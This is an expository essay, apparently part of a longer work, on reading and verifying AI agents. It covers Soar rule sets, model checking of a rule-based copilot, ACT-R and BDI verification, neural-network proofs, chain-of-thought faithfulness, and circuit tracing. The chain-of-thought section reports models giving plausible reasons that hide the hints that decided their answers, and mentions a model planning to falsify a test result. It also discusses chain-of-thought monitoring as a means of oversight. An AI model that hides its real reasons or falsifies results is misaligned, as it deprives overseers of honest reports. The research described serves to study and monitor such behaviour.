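| Assembler | Assembling circuit boards | 293 | 105,015 | 8.6 | 21.9 |
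| Dispatcher | Routing messages | 1,953 | 113,938 | 8.6 | 18.3 |
| Merle | Scheduling a windscreen factory | 624 | 105,699 | 9.1 | 43.2 |
| Radar | Classifying aircraft | 341 | 105,207 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| SCA-Fixed | Learning categories from examples | 48 | 154,251 | 8.0 | 25.1 |
| SCA-Random | Learning categories from examples | 48 | 119,902 | 8.0 | 14.9 |
| Sched | Scheduling jobs on two machines | 418 | 116,968 | 12.4 | 34.0 |

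In six of the seven agents, the learned rules were on average about two to five times as long as the ones people had written. Length, counted in conditions, is a crude measure of how hard a rule is to read, as the two subtraction rules show. The total number of rules is stronger evidence of the difficulty. At one minute per rule, a person would need about 220 eight-hour days to read all the rules Merle learned.

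Doorenbos also measured how many rules each change to working memory affected, which bears on how far a reader can consider a rule in isolation. He counted a rule as affected if the changed item met the fixed tests in at least one of the rule's conditions. Earlier studies of small, hand-written systems had found 20 to 30 affected rules per change. In his agents, with 100,000 rules, the average was on the order of 10,000. Most of those rules would not fire, because their other conditions did not hold. But a person who wants to predict what the agent would have done with a different reading would have to check them, and would need software to do it.

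However, many rules in a set of a hundred thousand can express the same idea. When Dispatcher-Soar had learned its first 10,112 rules, Doorenbos and colleagues sorted them by function. About 38 per cent were memorised answers from the database, 30 per cent helped it choose between its methods, and 32 per cent helped carry out operators. A person can understand the memorised answers without reading them all, as with a telephone directory. Many of Assembler's rules were similar, as each identified the right slot for a part on one particular board.

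All these agents used Soar's older learning method. The newer one might have shortened the list for an agent like Sched, whose rules, according to Doorenbos, were mostly specific because they contained particular numbers. It could help much less with Dispatcher's memorised answers, because each records a different fact.

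## What could be proved about a rule-based agent

A trace describes one run of an agent, but someone who has to approve the agent for use wants to know about every run it could have. Langenfeld, Westphal and colleagues point out in *But does it really do that?* (2018) that observing repeated runs of a cognitive model is not guaranteed to reveal its defects.

An early Soar copilot had a defect of this kind. In *Formal Assurance for Cooperative Intelligent Autonomous Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues (2018) describe 15 rules they wrote for a copilot that helps a human pilot through an engine failure during takeoff. To avoid an impasse whenever nothing in working memory changed, they added a counter that forced a change. In the flight simulator, some event always occurred before the counter grew too large. They then translated the rules for Uppaal, a program that checks every possible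 run of a model, and found that the counter would go out of range if nothing happened for long enough. The fault may have been harmless, since Soar allows much larger numbers than Uppaal, but no trace from the simulator would have revealed it.

Uppaal is a model checker, a tool that automatically examines every state a formal model can reach. It either proves a property or finds a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) explains that simulation tests a system in given scenarios, whereas formal analysis guarantees a property in all the environments the model covers. The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the model, which somebody has to write.

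### The takeoff rule as a state machine

For the tiltrotor copilot with the takeoff rule, Bhattacharyya and colleagues built a program that translates Soar rules into the language of another model checker, nuXmv. With shortened names, the takeoff rule becomes:

```
next(operator) =
  case
    step = run  &  name = takeoff
      &  flight-mode = vertical
      &  throttle < 0.9            : takeoff;
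    TRUE                           : operator;
  esac
```

The text before the first colon is a guard containing the conditions of the Soar rule. If the guard is true, the operator in the next state is takeoff. The last line leaves the operator unchanged in all other situations. The variable "step" imitates Soar's cycle by alternating between "start", when the model determines which rules could apply, and "run", when it applies one. The translator handles the other rules the same way, and together the guarded changes describe every move the copilot can make.

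A state of this model is one combination of values for all its variables. Suppose the flight mode has two values, the throttle moves in tenths from 0 to 1, the operator is takeoff, hover or none, and the pilot either has or has not agreed to depart. That makes 2 × 11 × 3 × 2 = 132 states. A simple model checker begins with the possible starting states, keeps adding every state that one move can reach from those it already has, and stops when it finds nothing new. If none of these states breaks the rule under test, no run of any length will break it.

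The real throttle reading can be any number in its range, so nobody could list the copilot's states one by one. nuXmv instead uses formulas that describe sets of states, such as "throttle < 0.9".

### What a temporal property asserts

The engineer also has to write down what the agent should do. nuXmv accepts statements in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used several forms:

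- The throttle is never above 1.0.
- The altitude will at some point exceed 10,000.
- Whenever the copilot selects the operator for an excessive GPS error, it will later mark the sensor as unreliable.
- The copilot does not change the sensor it uses until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees.

The sensor property comes from a scenario in which tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The copilot compares the GPS position with those from a laser scanner and a motion sensor, warns the pilot, and waits for the pilot to accept or reject the warning. A run in which the copilot switches sensors too early would refute the property, and nuXmv found no such run in the translated agent.

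In standard temporal logic, "p until q" is true only if q eventually happens. On a flight where every sensor works, the pilot never has anything to agree to, so the formula would be false even though the copilot had behaved correctly. An engineer who only wants to forbid an early switch needs a formula that also holds on flights where no switch is ever due.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked properties at two levels. They first described the pilot and the copilot as two components, each with requirements, and used a tool called AGREE to prove what followed if both met their requirements. For example, the active sensor doesn't change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. The pilot's requirements are assumptions because nobody can force a human to meet them, though an interface can enforce some by greying out a button. The researchers then used nuXmv to check whether the Soar program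 met the copilot's requirements.

They ran 24 queries for the sensor scenario and 26 for a second scenario, in which a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad and the pilot aborts the landing. The queries took 6 to 67 execution steps in the sensor scenario and 44 to 140 in the aborted landing.

### Nine errors in and around the copilot

Bhattacharyya and colleagues list nine errors that they found through this work. Five were in the copilot itself.

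| Where the error was | Number | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the copilot | 5 | It missed the pilot's answer to a sensor warning. It missed the pilot's choice after an aborted landing. It did not reset the "abort landing" signal after dealing with it. A throttle condition had a gap. It did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable. |
| Translation from Soar | 2 | The translator included an internal Soar item that it should have left out. It gave some variables the wrong type. |
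| Requirements for the copilot | 1 | Misplaced parentheses affected the choice of recommended sensor. |
| Assumptions about the pilot | 1 | The pilot's choice of landing site came one step too late. |

The throttle error is the most relevant to readability. The copilot's conditions covered readings below 0.9 and above 0.9, but not 0.9 itself, because someone had left out "or equal to". This allowed the throttle to rise above 1.0, its maximum. Both comparisons are easy to read, and each looks right on its own. A reader would notice the gap only by asking what happens at exactly 0.9, and a trace in which readings went from 0.88 to 0.93 would not reveal it. A model checker checks 0.9 along with every other value, so nobody has to suspect it first. Bhattacharyya and colleagues credit the flaws they found to verification and simulation together, so their account does not show how many simulation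 alone would have missed.

The errors in the translator are more worrying, because they affect the proofs. Soar does not require programmers to declare whether a variable is a whole number, a decimal or a word, so the translator must infer it from the rules. It got the type of the air-brake variable wrong, and properties that should have failed then passed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not explain why, but the wrong type probably made the model contradict itself. If the brake must move to 0.5 but can only hold whole numbers, the model has no legal next state. Any statement about all runs is then true by default, because there are no runs.

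The developers became suspicious because these properties passed immediately. If they had tested only statements they expected to be true, they might have mistaken the results for success. It is therefore sensible to include some statements known to be false and confirm that the checker rejects them. A human reader may also misunderstand a rule, but rarely in a way that makes every claim about the agent seem true.

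### What the copilot proofs left out

The translator gives an operator either priority or no priority, while Soar has a much richer set of preferences. The translator puts operators with priority at the top of the list of cases, and nuXmv takes the first case whose guard is true. If two rules without priority proposed takeoff and hovering at the same time, the nuXmv model would select whichever came first in the list, while Soar would reach an impasse and open a substate. A proof about the model might not cover what Soar did next. The takeoff code above also leaves the operator in place when its guard becomes false, whereas Soar withdraws the proposal.

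The checked property did not fully match the requirement either. In AGREE, the active sensor had to stay the same unless the pilot agreed that it was unreliable and another reliable sensor was available, in which case the copilot had to switch to the recommended one. The Soar program did not represent a recommended sensor, partly because its developers had worked in parallel with the people who wrote the requirements. Referring to a variable's previous value is also awkward in nuXmv. The checked property therefore forbids switching too early but doesn't specify which sensor the copilot switches to. A copilot that switched from one broken sensor to another would satisfy it, and the actual copilot did not check whether the new sensor was reliable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues noticed this when they compared the requirements with the nuXmv model.

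The proofs also depend on a model of the aircraft, which contained facts taken from the flight simulator, such as how altitude responds to throttle. Without this model, nuXmv produced counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, or a faulty sensor recovered before the copilot had diagnosed it. Each assumption that rules out a counterexample also narrows what the proofs cover. It is reasonable to assume that a healthy aircraft climbs at full throttle, but a real one might have a broken engine, and a sensor could plausibly recover by itself.

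The copilot in this study did not learn. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* so that it learns from reward when a pilot wants to hear about sensor errors. They divided errors into four ranges. The copilot must never call a sensor unreliable in the normal range and must always do so in the most serious one. In the two middle ranges, the pilot's agreement makes future alerts more likely and disagreement makes them less likely. The formal model includes the fixed rules at both ends and the exchange of messages, but not how the likelihoods change. This is a reasonable way to contain learning, as long as nothing the copilot learns to do in the middle ranges can cause harm.

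Ganeriwala and colleagues also tested the assumption that pilots answer alerts. They had a tool add a fault in which the pilot says nothing, and it returned this counterexample:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | 1 | 1 |
| Copilot's verdict on it | unreliable | unreliable |
| Pilot's answer | none | none |
| Reliable alternative at the previous step | yes | yes |

The copilot keeps using a sensor that it considers unreliable, although it has a better one and the pilot never objects to switching. The table is as easy to read as a short symbolic trace, but it describes a flight that never took place. In the simulated system, the copilot can switch by itself if the pilot has not answered within five seconds and the error is serious enough.

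Each rule that an agent learns could be checked before use. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, an undated poster, describes a Soar agent that learns offline and passes its new rules to the working agent only after verification. The Soar website's publication list includes a 2026 paper about translating Soar agents for PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities. PRISM might suit agents whose learned preferences leave some choices to chance.

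### Timed models of Soar and ACT-R

Verifying the engine-failure copilot of 2018 required a model checker that could handle time, because takeoff procedures depend on the order and speed of callouts. A translator turned each Soar rule into a timed automaton, a small state machine with a clock. The automaton stays in one state until the rule's conditions hold, then moves to another and carries out the rule's action. A scheduler controls when the automata run. Bhattacharyya and colleagues could then check, for example, that the copilot always eventually calls "rotate", the signal to lift the nose, and that it responds correctly when the pilots must abandon the takeoff. The translator supported only two of the twelve kinds of preference the team counted in Soar, and it did not support arithmetic in a rule's actions.

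ACT-R presented a more basic obstacle, because a proof requires an exact definition of what each rule does. Gall and Frühwirth found that ACT-R had a well-defined psychological theory but no formal account of how its rules run. They wrote one, leaving out timing, activation, utility and the method of choosing between matching rules. They also translated ACT-R models into Constraint Handling Rules, a programming language with established analysis tools, and proved the translation sound and complete, meaning that the translated program can do everything the model can do under their definition and nothing else. The copilot's translator had no such proof, and two of the nine errors show why one is useful.

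The translation also lets researchers test whether a model is confluent, meaning that it reaches the same result whichever matching rule fires first. If an ACT-R model passes, its utilities may affect the steps it takes but not the result, so their absence from the trace matters less to a reader.

*On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models* (Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, 2019) uses timed automata instead. One set represents the architecture and can be reused for other models, while another represents the rules and facts of a particular model. When a rule requests a fact, the checker explores what would follow from retrieving each matching fact, and it does the same when several rules match. Suppose that the addition model has stored both "3 + 4 = 7" and a classmate's "3 + 4 = 8". A single trace shows only the fact that was more active at the time, but the checker would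 report that the model can answer eight.

They looked mainly for wrong results and for deadlocks, in which no rule can fire although the task is unfinished. The times below come from exhaustive searches.

| Model | Size | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding nine by counting | 4 rules, 1,000 facts | 165 | 2.7 seconds |
| Adding 999 by counting | 4 rules, 1,000 facts | 29,931 | 254.8 seconds |
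| Counting with a separate rule for each step | 1,000 rules | 17,230 | 11.9 seconds |
| A published theory of how people reason about space | About 40 rules | 701 | 0.146 seconds |

The spatial model had no deadlocks for any combination of two premises and a conclusion. This is encouraging for a real research model, and Langenfeld and colleagues expect modellers to run such checks while they work. But counting is an easy case, because each step has few alternatives. In a copilot, one extra warning light that can be on or off at any time may double the number of states, and ten may multiply it by about a thousand.

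The searches also assume perfect memory. An ACT-R model that fails to recall a fact gets stuck if it has no rule for that situation, so a model with no deadlocks under perfect memory may still deadlock when recall fails. In 2019, Langenfeld and colleagues had to translate each model's rules by hand. Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski reported in *A framework for the formal operational description of ACT-R* (2020) that this step could be automated.

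### Correct decisions in the wrong world

Much of the work on proving things about symbolic agents concerns belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs about the world, goals, and plans they have committed to. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) proposed analysing such a system's decision-making separately. Engineers had usually described a system's decisions and continuous motion in one model, and these models became unmanageable as the decisions grew more complex.

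The group's model checker, AJPF, works on agent programs in languages that have an interpreter written in its Java toolkit. It can therefore check the program that will make the decisions without first translating its rules into another language.

Dennis gives a small example with two rules. If the agent believes there is an obstacle, it should stop, and if it believes there is a path, it should follow the path. Four combinations of beliefs are possible, and the checker tries them all. The rules conflict when the agent believes there is both an obstacle and a path, and nobody has specified which rule takes priority. According to Dennis, the errors her group finds are typically of this sort, where the developers thought about each event but not several at once.

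Once someone has fixed the priority, the checker can prove that an agent that believes there is an obstacle will try to stop. The proof doesn't cover whether the agent will notice an obstacle, which depends on the other software that turns sensor data into beliefs, or whether the vehicle will stop, which depends on the control system, the brakes and the road. The copilot had the same limits, since it relied on a Java program to calculate the sensor errors and on an aircraft to respond. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the copilot repeated some commands because the Java program took time to carry out what Soar had issued. They had to store a copy of each command so that the copilot would wait.

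This separation makes proofs feasible and can also help investigators after an accident. If the agent has been proved to try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle, and it did not try, they can concentrate on why it lacked that belief.

A correct program can also follow the wrong rules. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home meant to evacuate people in a fire. It judged actions by the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology that, among other conditions, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The developers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Evacuating at night had a positive total value, 10 − 1 = 9, but people needed the lights to see their way out. The lights therefore counted as a bad consequence used to achieve safety,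 which the principle forbids, so the house did not evacuate.

Each line of this model is short and readable. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people could have approved it without spotting the problem, and admit that they had not fully grasped the conditions themselves. They draw a distinction between two kinds of property:

- The program applies its ethical theory correctly. In another system, they proved that a robot would choose a task that broke Asimov's third law, which tells it to protect itself, only if every other task broke one of the two higher laws.
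- The rules lead to the right action in particular situations, such as evacuating whenever there is a fire, by day or night.

The house would pass the first kind of test and fail the second. The proof about the robot likewise did not cover whether Asimov's laws are what people want. Proof cannot replace the rationale that Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules, though a test like "evacuate in any fire" can at least reveal that an agent's rules are flawed.

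### What can be proved about neural networks

We can prove things about neural networks too. Consider a tiny network that scores takeoff and hovering and picks whichever scores higher. Hovering always scores 1. Takeoff scores 9 − 10 × throttle, with negative results replaced by zero. This cut-off, known as ReLU, is a common building block of networks. We can prove that the network never chooses takeoff with a throttle of 0.9 or more. If the cut-off applies, takeoff scores 0. If it does not, takeoff scores 9 − 10 × throttle, which is at most 0 at these throttles. Hovering wins in both cases. This proof covers infinitely many inputs and does not require anyone to understand why the network has those weights.

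Neural networks are hard to verify because there are so many cases to cover. Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification tools can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of units. A rule such as the one for takeoff has a few conditions on named quantities, and most of the agent's other rules are unrelated to it.

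Verifying a neural agent over many steps is harder still, because each action changes the network's next input. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* studies agents made from ReLU networks in environments that can respond to an action in more than one way. It proves that whether such an agent can ever reach a given situation is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable, but it is still PSPACE-hard, and no known method for solving PSPACE-hard problems stays fast as they grow.

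The same question is undecidable in general for rule-based agents too, because rules that can raise, lower and test two unlimited counters can imitate any computer program. These results therefore do not show that an agent can be verified just because it uses rules. The copilot was easier to verify because it was small, its variables had names, and its developers kept the heavy calculations out of it. A model checker might also be unable to verify an agent with a hundred thousand learned rules.

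In 2020, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues studied agents that use a neural network to interpret their surroundings and ordinary control logic to select actions. They developed a method for proving what such agents can achieve within a fixed number of steps. The proofs cover perception, which Dennis's obstacle example leaves out, but they require additional computation to analyse the network.

To prove a property of a network, an engineer also has to state that property exactly. An engineer can type "the sensor does not change until the pilot agrees" into a model checker because the copilot has one variable for the sensor and another for the pilot's answer. A network that processes camera images has only pixels as inputs, and nobody can write a formula for all the images that contain an obstacle. Engineers can prove that small changes to one particular image will not alter the network's answer,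 which is useful but much narrower. With a language model, the pilot might agree by saying "yes", "fine, switch" or "if you must", and a proof would first need an exact definition of which sentences count as agreement.

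## What can be read in language models instead

Even if people can prove little about a language model, they can still read its chain of thought, which is the text it writes before its answer. They can also study the activity inside the network, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain in terms people can follow.

Chain of thought looks much like a symbolic trace, and many researchers treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 out of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), where a wrong reading could do the most harm.

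### Why text before an answer need not cause it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network processes all the text so far. When it gets to the answer, its input includes both the question and the chain of thought, so the answer can depend on either.

Suppose someone gives a language model the copilot's readings and asks whether to take off or hover. The model writes "The throttle is at 0.4, which is below the limit, so takeoff is possible" and then answers "takeoff". The answer may depend on that sentence, or the readings alone may have determined it and the model wrote the sentence because similar sentences tend to precede such answers in its training text. A reader can't tell which happened from the words alone. A Soar trace doesn't have this problem because it is a log of the execution.

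One way to tell the difference is to edit the text and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they cut chains of thought short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises their finding that the models could reach the correct answer despite such changes. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, though. If an experimenter changes 0.4 to 0.95 in the sentence above, the model may give the same answer because it ignored the sentence or because it used the question to correct the mistake. *Lie to Me* also describes evidence that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and with the structure of the reasoning.

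### Hints that the text leaves out

Also in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, as the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains. For instance, the first option might be correct in every sample question in the prompt. The feature affected the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention it. Instead, the models wrote plausible reasons for whichever answer the feature favoured.

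Developers have since used reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning models", which write at length before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the test that this and similar papers rely on. Researchers add a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, count the chain of thought as faithful only if it mentions the hint. For example, if hints changed 50 answers and the chain of thought mentioned the hint in 20 of those cases, the model would score 40 per cent. Such papers conclude that leading models' chains of thought are often highly unfaithful by this measure.

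Reasoning models do seem to be more faithful than their predecessors. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three of them were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although it used only one type of hint and one multiple-choice exam. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign of it is a model that gives the same answer to two opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. A model that says yes to both, with sensible-looking reasons each time, can't have got both answers from those reasons. Models with reasoning training did better here too, but were still not entirely faithful.

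The hint test is the second half of the earlier causal test, in which changing a factor that the record omits should not change the decision. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that leaving out a hint does not make a text unfaithful, because there is no reason to expect that everything a network computes can be put into a step-by-step story. That is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but the hint was in the prompt and decided the answer, so a reader who relied on the text would be wrong about why the model answered as it did. A detailed Soar trace would have listed any rule that tested for the hint.

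A better objection is that the test's result may not hold for harder tasks. In a LessWrong discussion of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, one commenter points out that following an obvious hint takes so little reasoning that the network can do it without writing anything. A long plan with many dependent steps may be too much for the model to work out without writing some of it down.

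### Enough information to monitor a model

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It agrees that not everything in a chain of thought should be taken at face value, but argues that an accurate account of every step is a very high bar that most safety work may not need. METR suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that a model can use for tasks that need memory or planning. The scratchpad then only has to contain enough for developers to monitor the model in practice, and METR's experiments suggest that it might.

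Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's relevant behaviour from its chain of thought and other outputs. It doesn't always go with faithfulness. A model that never mentions a trivial hint but writes out its plan to falsify a test result is unfaithful about the hint, yet its important behaviour is easy to monitor. According to *Lie to Me*, a model can also appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it omits key factors, and monitorability differs sharply between families of models.

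Also in 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and many co-authors published a paper calling chain-of-thought monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

The readability of a chain of thought may be fragile, partly because developers usually reward reasoning models only for the final answer. A chain of thought that leads to the right answer gets the same reward whether or not its steps are sound, so this training does nothing to ensure that the words mean what a reader thinks they mean.

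### Maze traces with checkable steps

It is hard to test how closely a large commercial model's answer is tied to its chain of thought, because the chains run to dozens of pages of ambiguous English and outsiders can't see the training data. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University therefore built small models whose traces have an exact meaning (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*).

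Their models find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, moving up, down, left or right. The training traces come from A\*, a standard search algorithm from 1968. A\* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells that it has finished with. It gives each cell n a score:

```
f(n) = g(n) + h(n)
```

Here g is the number of steps from the start, and h is an estimate of the steps that remain, calculated as the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A\* repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest score, closes it and adds its free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it closes the goal.

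Take a small maze with the start at column 1, row 3 and the goal at column 2, row 5, and suppose that the walls leave only one route. In the format that Valmeekam and colleagues used, the trace would be:

```
create 1 3 c0 c3
close  1 3 c0 c3
create 1 4 c1 c2
close  1 4 c1 c2
create 1 5 c2 c1
close  1 5 c2 c1
create 2 5 c3 c0
close  2 5 c3 c0
```

Each action is followed by the cell's two coordinates, then g and h. The third line adds the cell above the start, which is one step from the start (g) and at least two from the goal (h). The answer after the trace is up, up, right. This trace is as readable as one from Soar, because each line is a definite step of a known procedure.

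The researchers also wrote a validator that checks every line. It replays each trace and rejects any that enters a wall, adds a cell that is not next to the one just closed, closes a cell that was not open, or ends with a different path from the one in the answer.

Researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on maze data alone. Each had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. One model learned from 500,000 mazes without loops and another from 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls. The first solved 79.9 per cent of new loop-free mazes, and 97.7 per cent of those correct answers followed a valid trace. The second solved 56.2 per cent of new grids with random walls, and 81.1 per cent of those correct answers followed a valid trace, while the rest followed traces with at least one illegal step.

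Another model, trained on fewer mazes, did worse on searches longer than any in its training data. On the longest ones, only 51.8 per cent of its correct answers had valid traces. Even a model that rarely makes errors can produce many invalid traces, because a single bad line invalidates the whole trace. A trace of 4,250 tokens contains about 850 operations, and a model that got each one right 99.9 per cent of the time would produce a valid trace in only about 43 per cent of cases.

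### Correct traces against swapped ones

In the next experiment, which is harder to explain away, Valmeekam and colleagues kept the same mazes and correct answers but shuffled the traces between problems. Each training example now had a maze, an A\* search trace from an unrelated maze, and the correct path through the first maze. If models benefit from traces because they learn to search, the shuffling should have ruined their performance.

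The table gives the share of mazes solved. "Caves" are open, looping layouts that neither model saw in training.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | No loops | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

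The models with swapped traces did about as well as the others on mazes without loops and much better on caves, but none of their correct answers followed a valid trace. These models write out a well-formed search of the wrong maze and then give the right path through the real one, so a reader cannot learn from the trace how the model chose its path.

Yet the traces helped, since the model without any solved only 10 per cent. The reason is not obvious, but extra tokens may give the network more computation before it has to answer, regardless of their content. In a smaller experiment, the researchers varied the proportion of swapped traces. A few swapped traces lowered accuracy, but as the proportion grew past a certain point, accuracy rose again and eventually matched or exceeded that of the normal model. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

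They also continued training with reinforcement learning, which developers use for reasoning models. The random-walls model trained on correct traces improved from solving 56.2 to 89.1 per cent of mazes of its own kind, but the validity of its traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. In the model trained on mazes without loops, trace validity stayed at about 98 per cent as accuracy rose. *Position* (2025), by the same group, concludes that if even training on correct traces cannot guarantee valid ones, there is little reason to expect rewards for the right answer to do so.

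The group also tested the common assumption that a longer chain of thought means a harder problem. Length seems to have tracked difficulty only on mazes like those in the training data. The rank correlation between trace length and search difficulty was 0.98 on familiar mazes and 0.02 on unfamiliar ones. Given 100 grids with no walls, a model solved five, and in many cases it kept writing until it ran out of room.

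Scrambling the names in the copilot's trace made it unreadable, but the trace still listed the causes of each decision. A swapped A\* trace has the opposite problem, because it is readable but has no bearing on the maze being solved.

The implications for commercial language models are less clear. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that such text need not be meaningful. They deliberately trained the swapped models on mismatched traces, which no developer would do. Their comparison also changes the training data rather than the trace a finished model is writing, so it does not establish whether the normal models use their own traces. And these models had never learned English, where the meaning of a sentence strongly influences what people write next. The researchers did get largely consistent results when they fine-tuned a pre-trained 8-billion-parameter language model on the same mazes,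 which weakens that last reservation a little. They recommend checking a model's answers independently instead of relying on its chain of thought for safety.

### Circuit tracing, from Dallas to Austin

Mechanistic interpretability studies the numbers that produce a model's words, so it doesn't depend on whether those words accurately describe the model's reasoning. But a single unit in the network usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't just label the units one by one.

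Anthropic's method is called circuit tracing. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe it, the researchers first train a second network to imitate part of the first. The imitation consists of "features", of which only a few are active at once, and many of them turn out to respond to one recognisable idea. A researcher labels a feature by looking at pieces of text that activate it. For a given prompt, the researchers can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

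```
contribution of s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for Texas has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a feature for saying "Austin", while a feature for saying a capital has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4. They contribute 2 and 1.2, for a total of 3.2. Without the Texas feature, the total would be only 1.2. Soar's numeric preferences are added in the same way, and a person can separate either sum into its contributions. In a language model, these can be drawn as a graph with features as points and contributions as arrows.

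*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In its opening example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised that Dallas and Austin go together, and the graph contained both routes. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The second was a shortcut from Dallas directly to "Austin".

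The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas activity with California activity from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

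This is the first half of the causal test, carried out inside a neural network. It also addresses McDermott's complaint about names better than most programs do. A researcher chose the label "Texas", just as a programmer chose "takeoff", and either could have been wishful thinking. But the researchers fixed their labels before they measured the effects, and if the "Texas" feature group had nothing to do with Texas, replacing it with the one labelled "California" would probably not have made the model produce the capital of California.

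However, the Dallas graph is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. There are several reasons:

- The imitation is rough. In an 18-layer test model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original for 50 per cent of a set of prompts that left out the easiest cases. For each graph, the researchers add correction terms to make up the difference, and nobody can interpret those.
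- The method shows which information moves from one word to another, but not why the network moved it.
- The graphs are enormous. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the points and a fifth of the behaviour explained, and still leaves hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. People then group the points by hand.

The last of these will be familiar from TacAir-Soar's 6,000 rule firings, except that a pilot's mission took much longer than choosing one word.

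A graph may also show the wrong steps. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* tested Anthropic's type of imitation on a toy network whose workings were known in advance. The imitation could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps that gave the same output, and the usual pressure to keep few features active encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. If the problem is common, a graph that shows a shortcut is weak evidence that the model took one. The two-step route from Dallas is less open to doubt, because this error removes steps from the graph rather than adding them, and the swap to California supports the route independently.

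### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a more recent method that needs no imitation network. It lists the words that a model's internal activity disposes it to say, now or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At each layer, the network holds a long list of numbers, h, for every token. The researchers measure how a small change in h would alter the list at the final layer, and average this over later positions and 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix J, the Jacobian. They then treat the rest of the network as if it were just this matrix and convert the result into a score for each word:

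```
scores = softmax( W · normalise( J · h ) )
```

W is the model's own table for turning its final layer into words, and softmax converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. The averaging separates the words the model is generally ready to produce from those it happens to produce in one context.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the answer matching the new word 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the middle step also took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the "spider"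 direction did not merely encode the answer 8.

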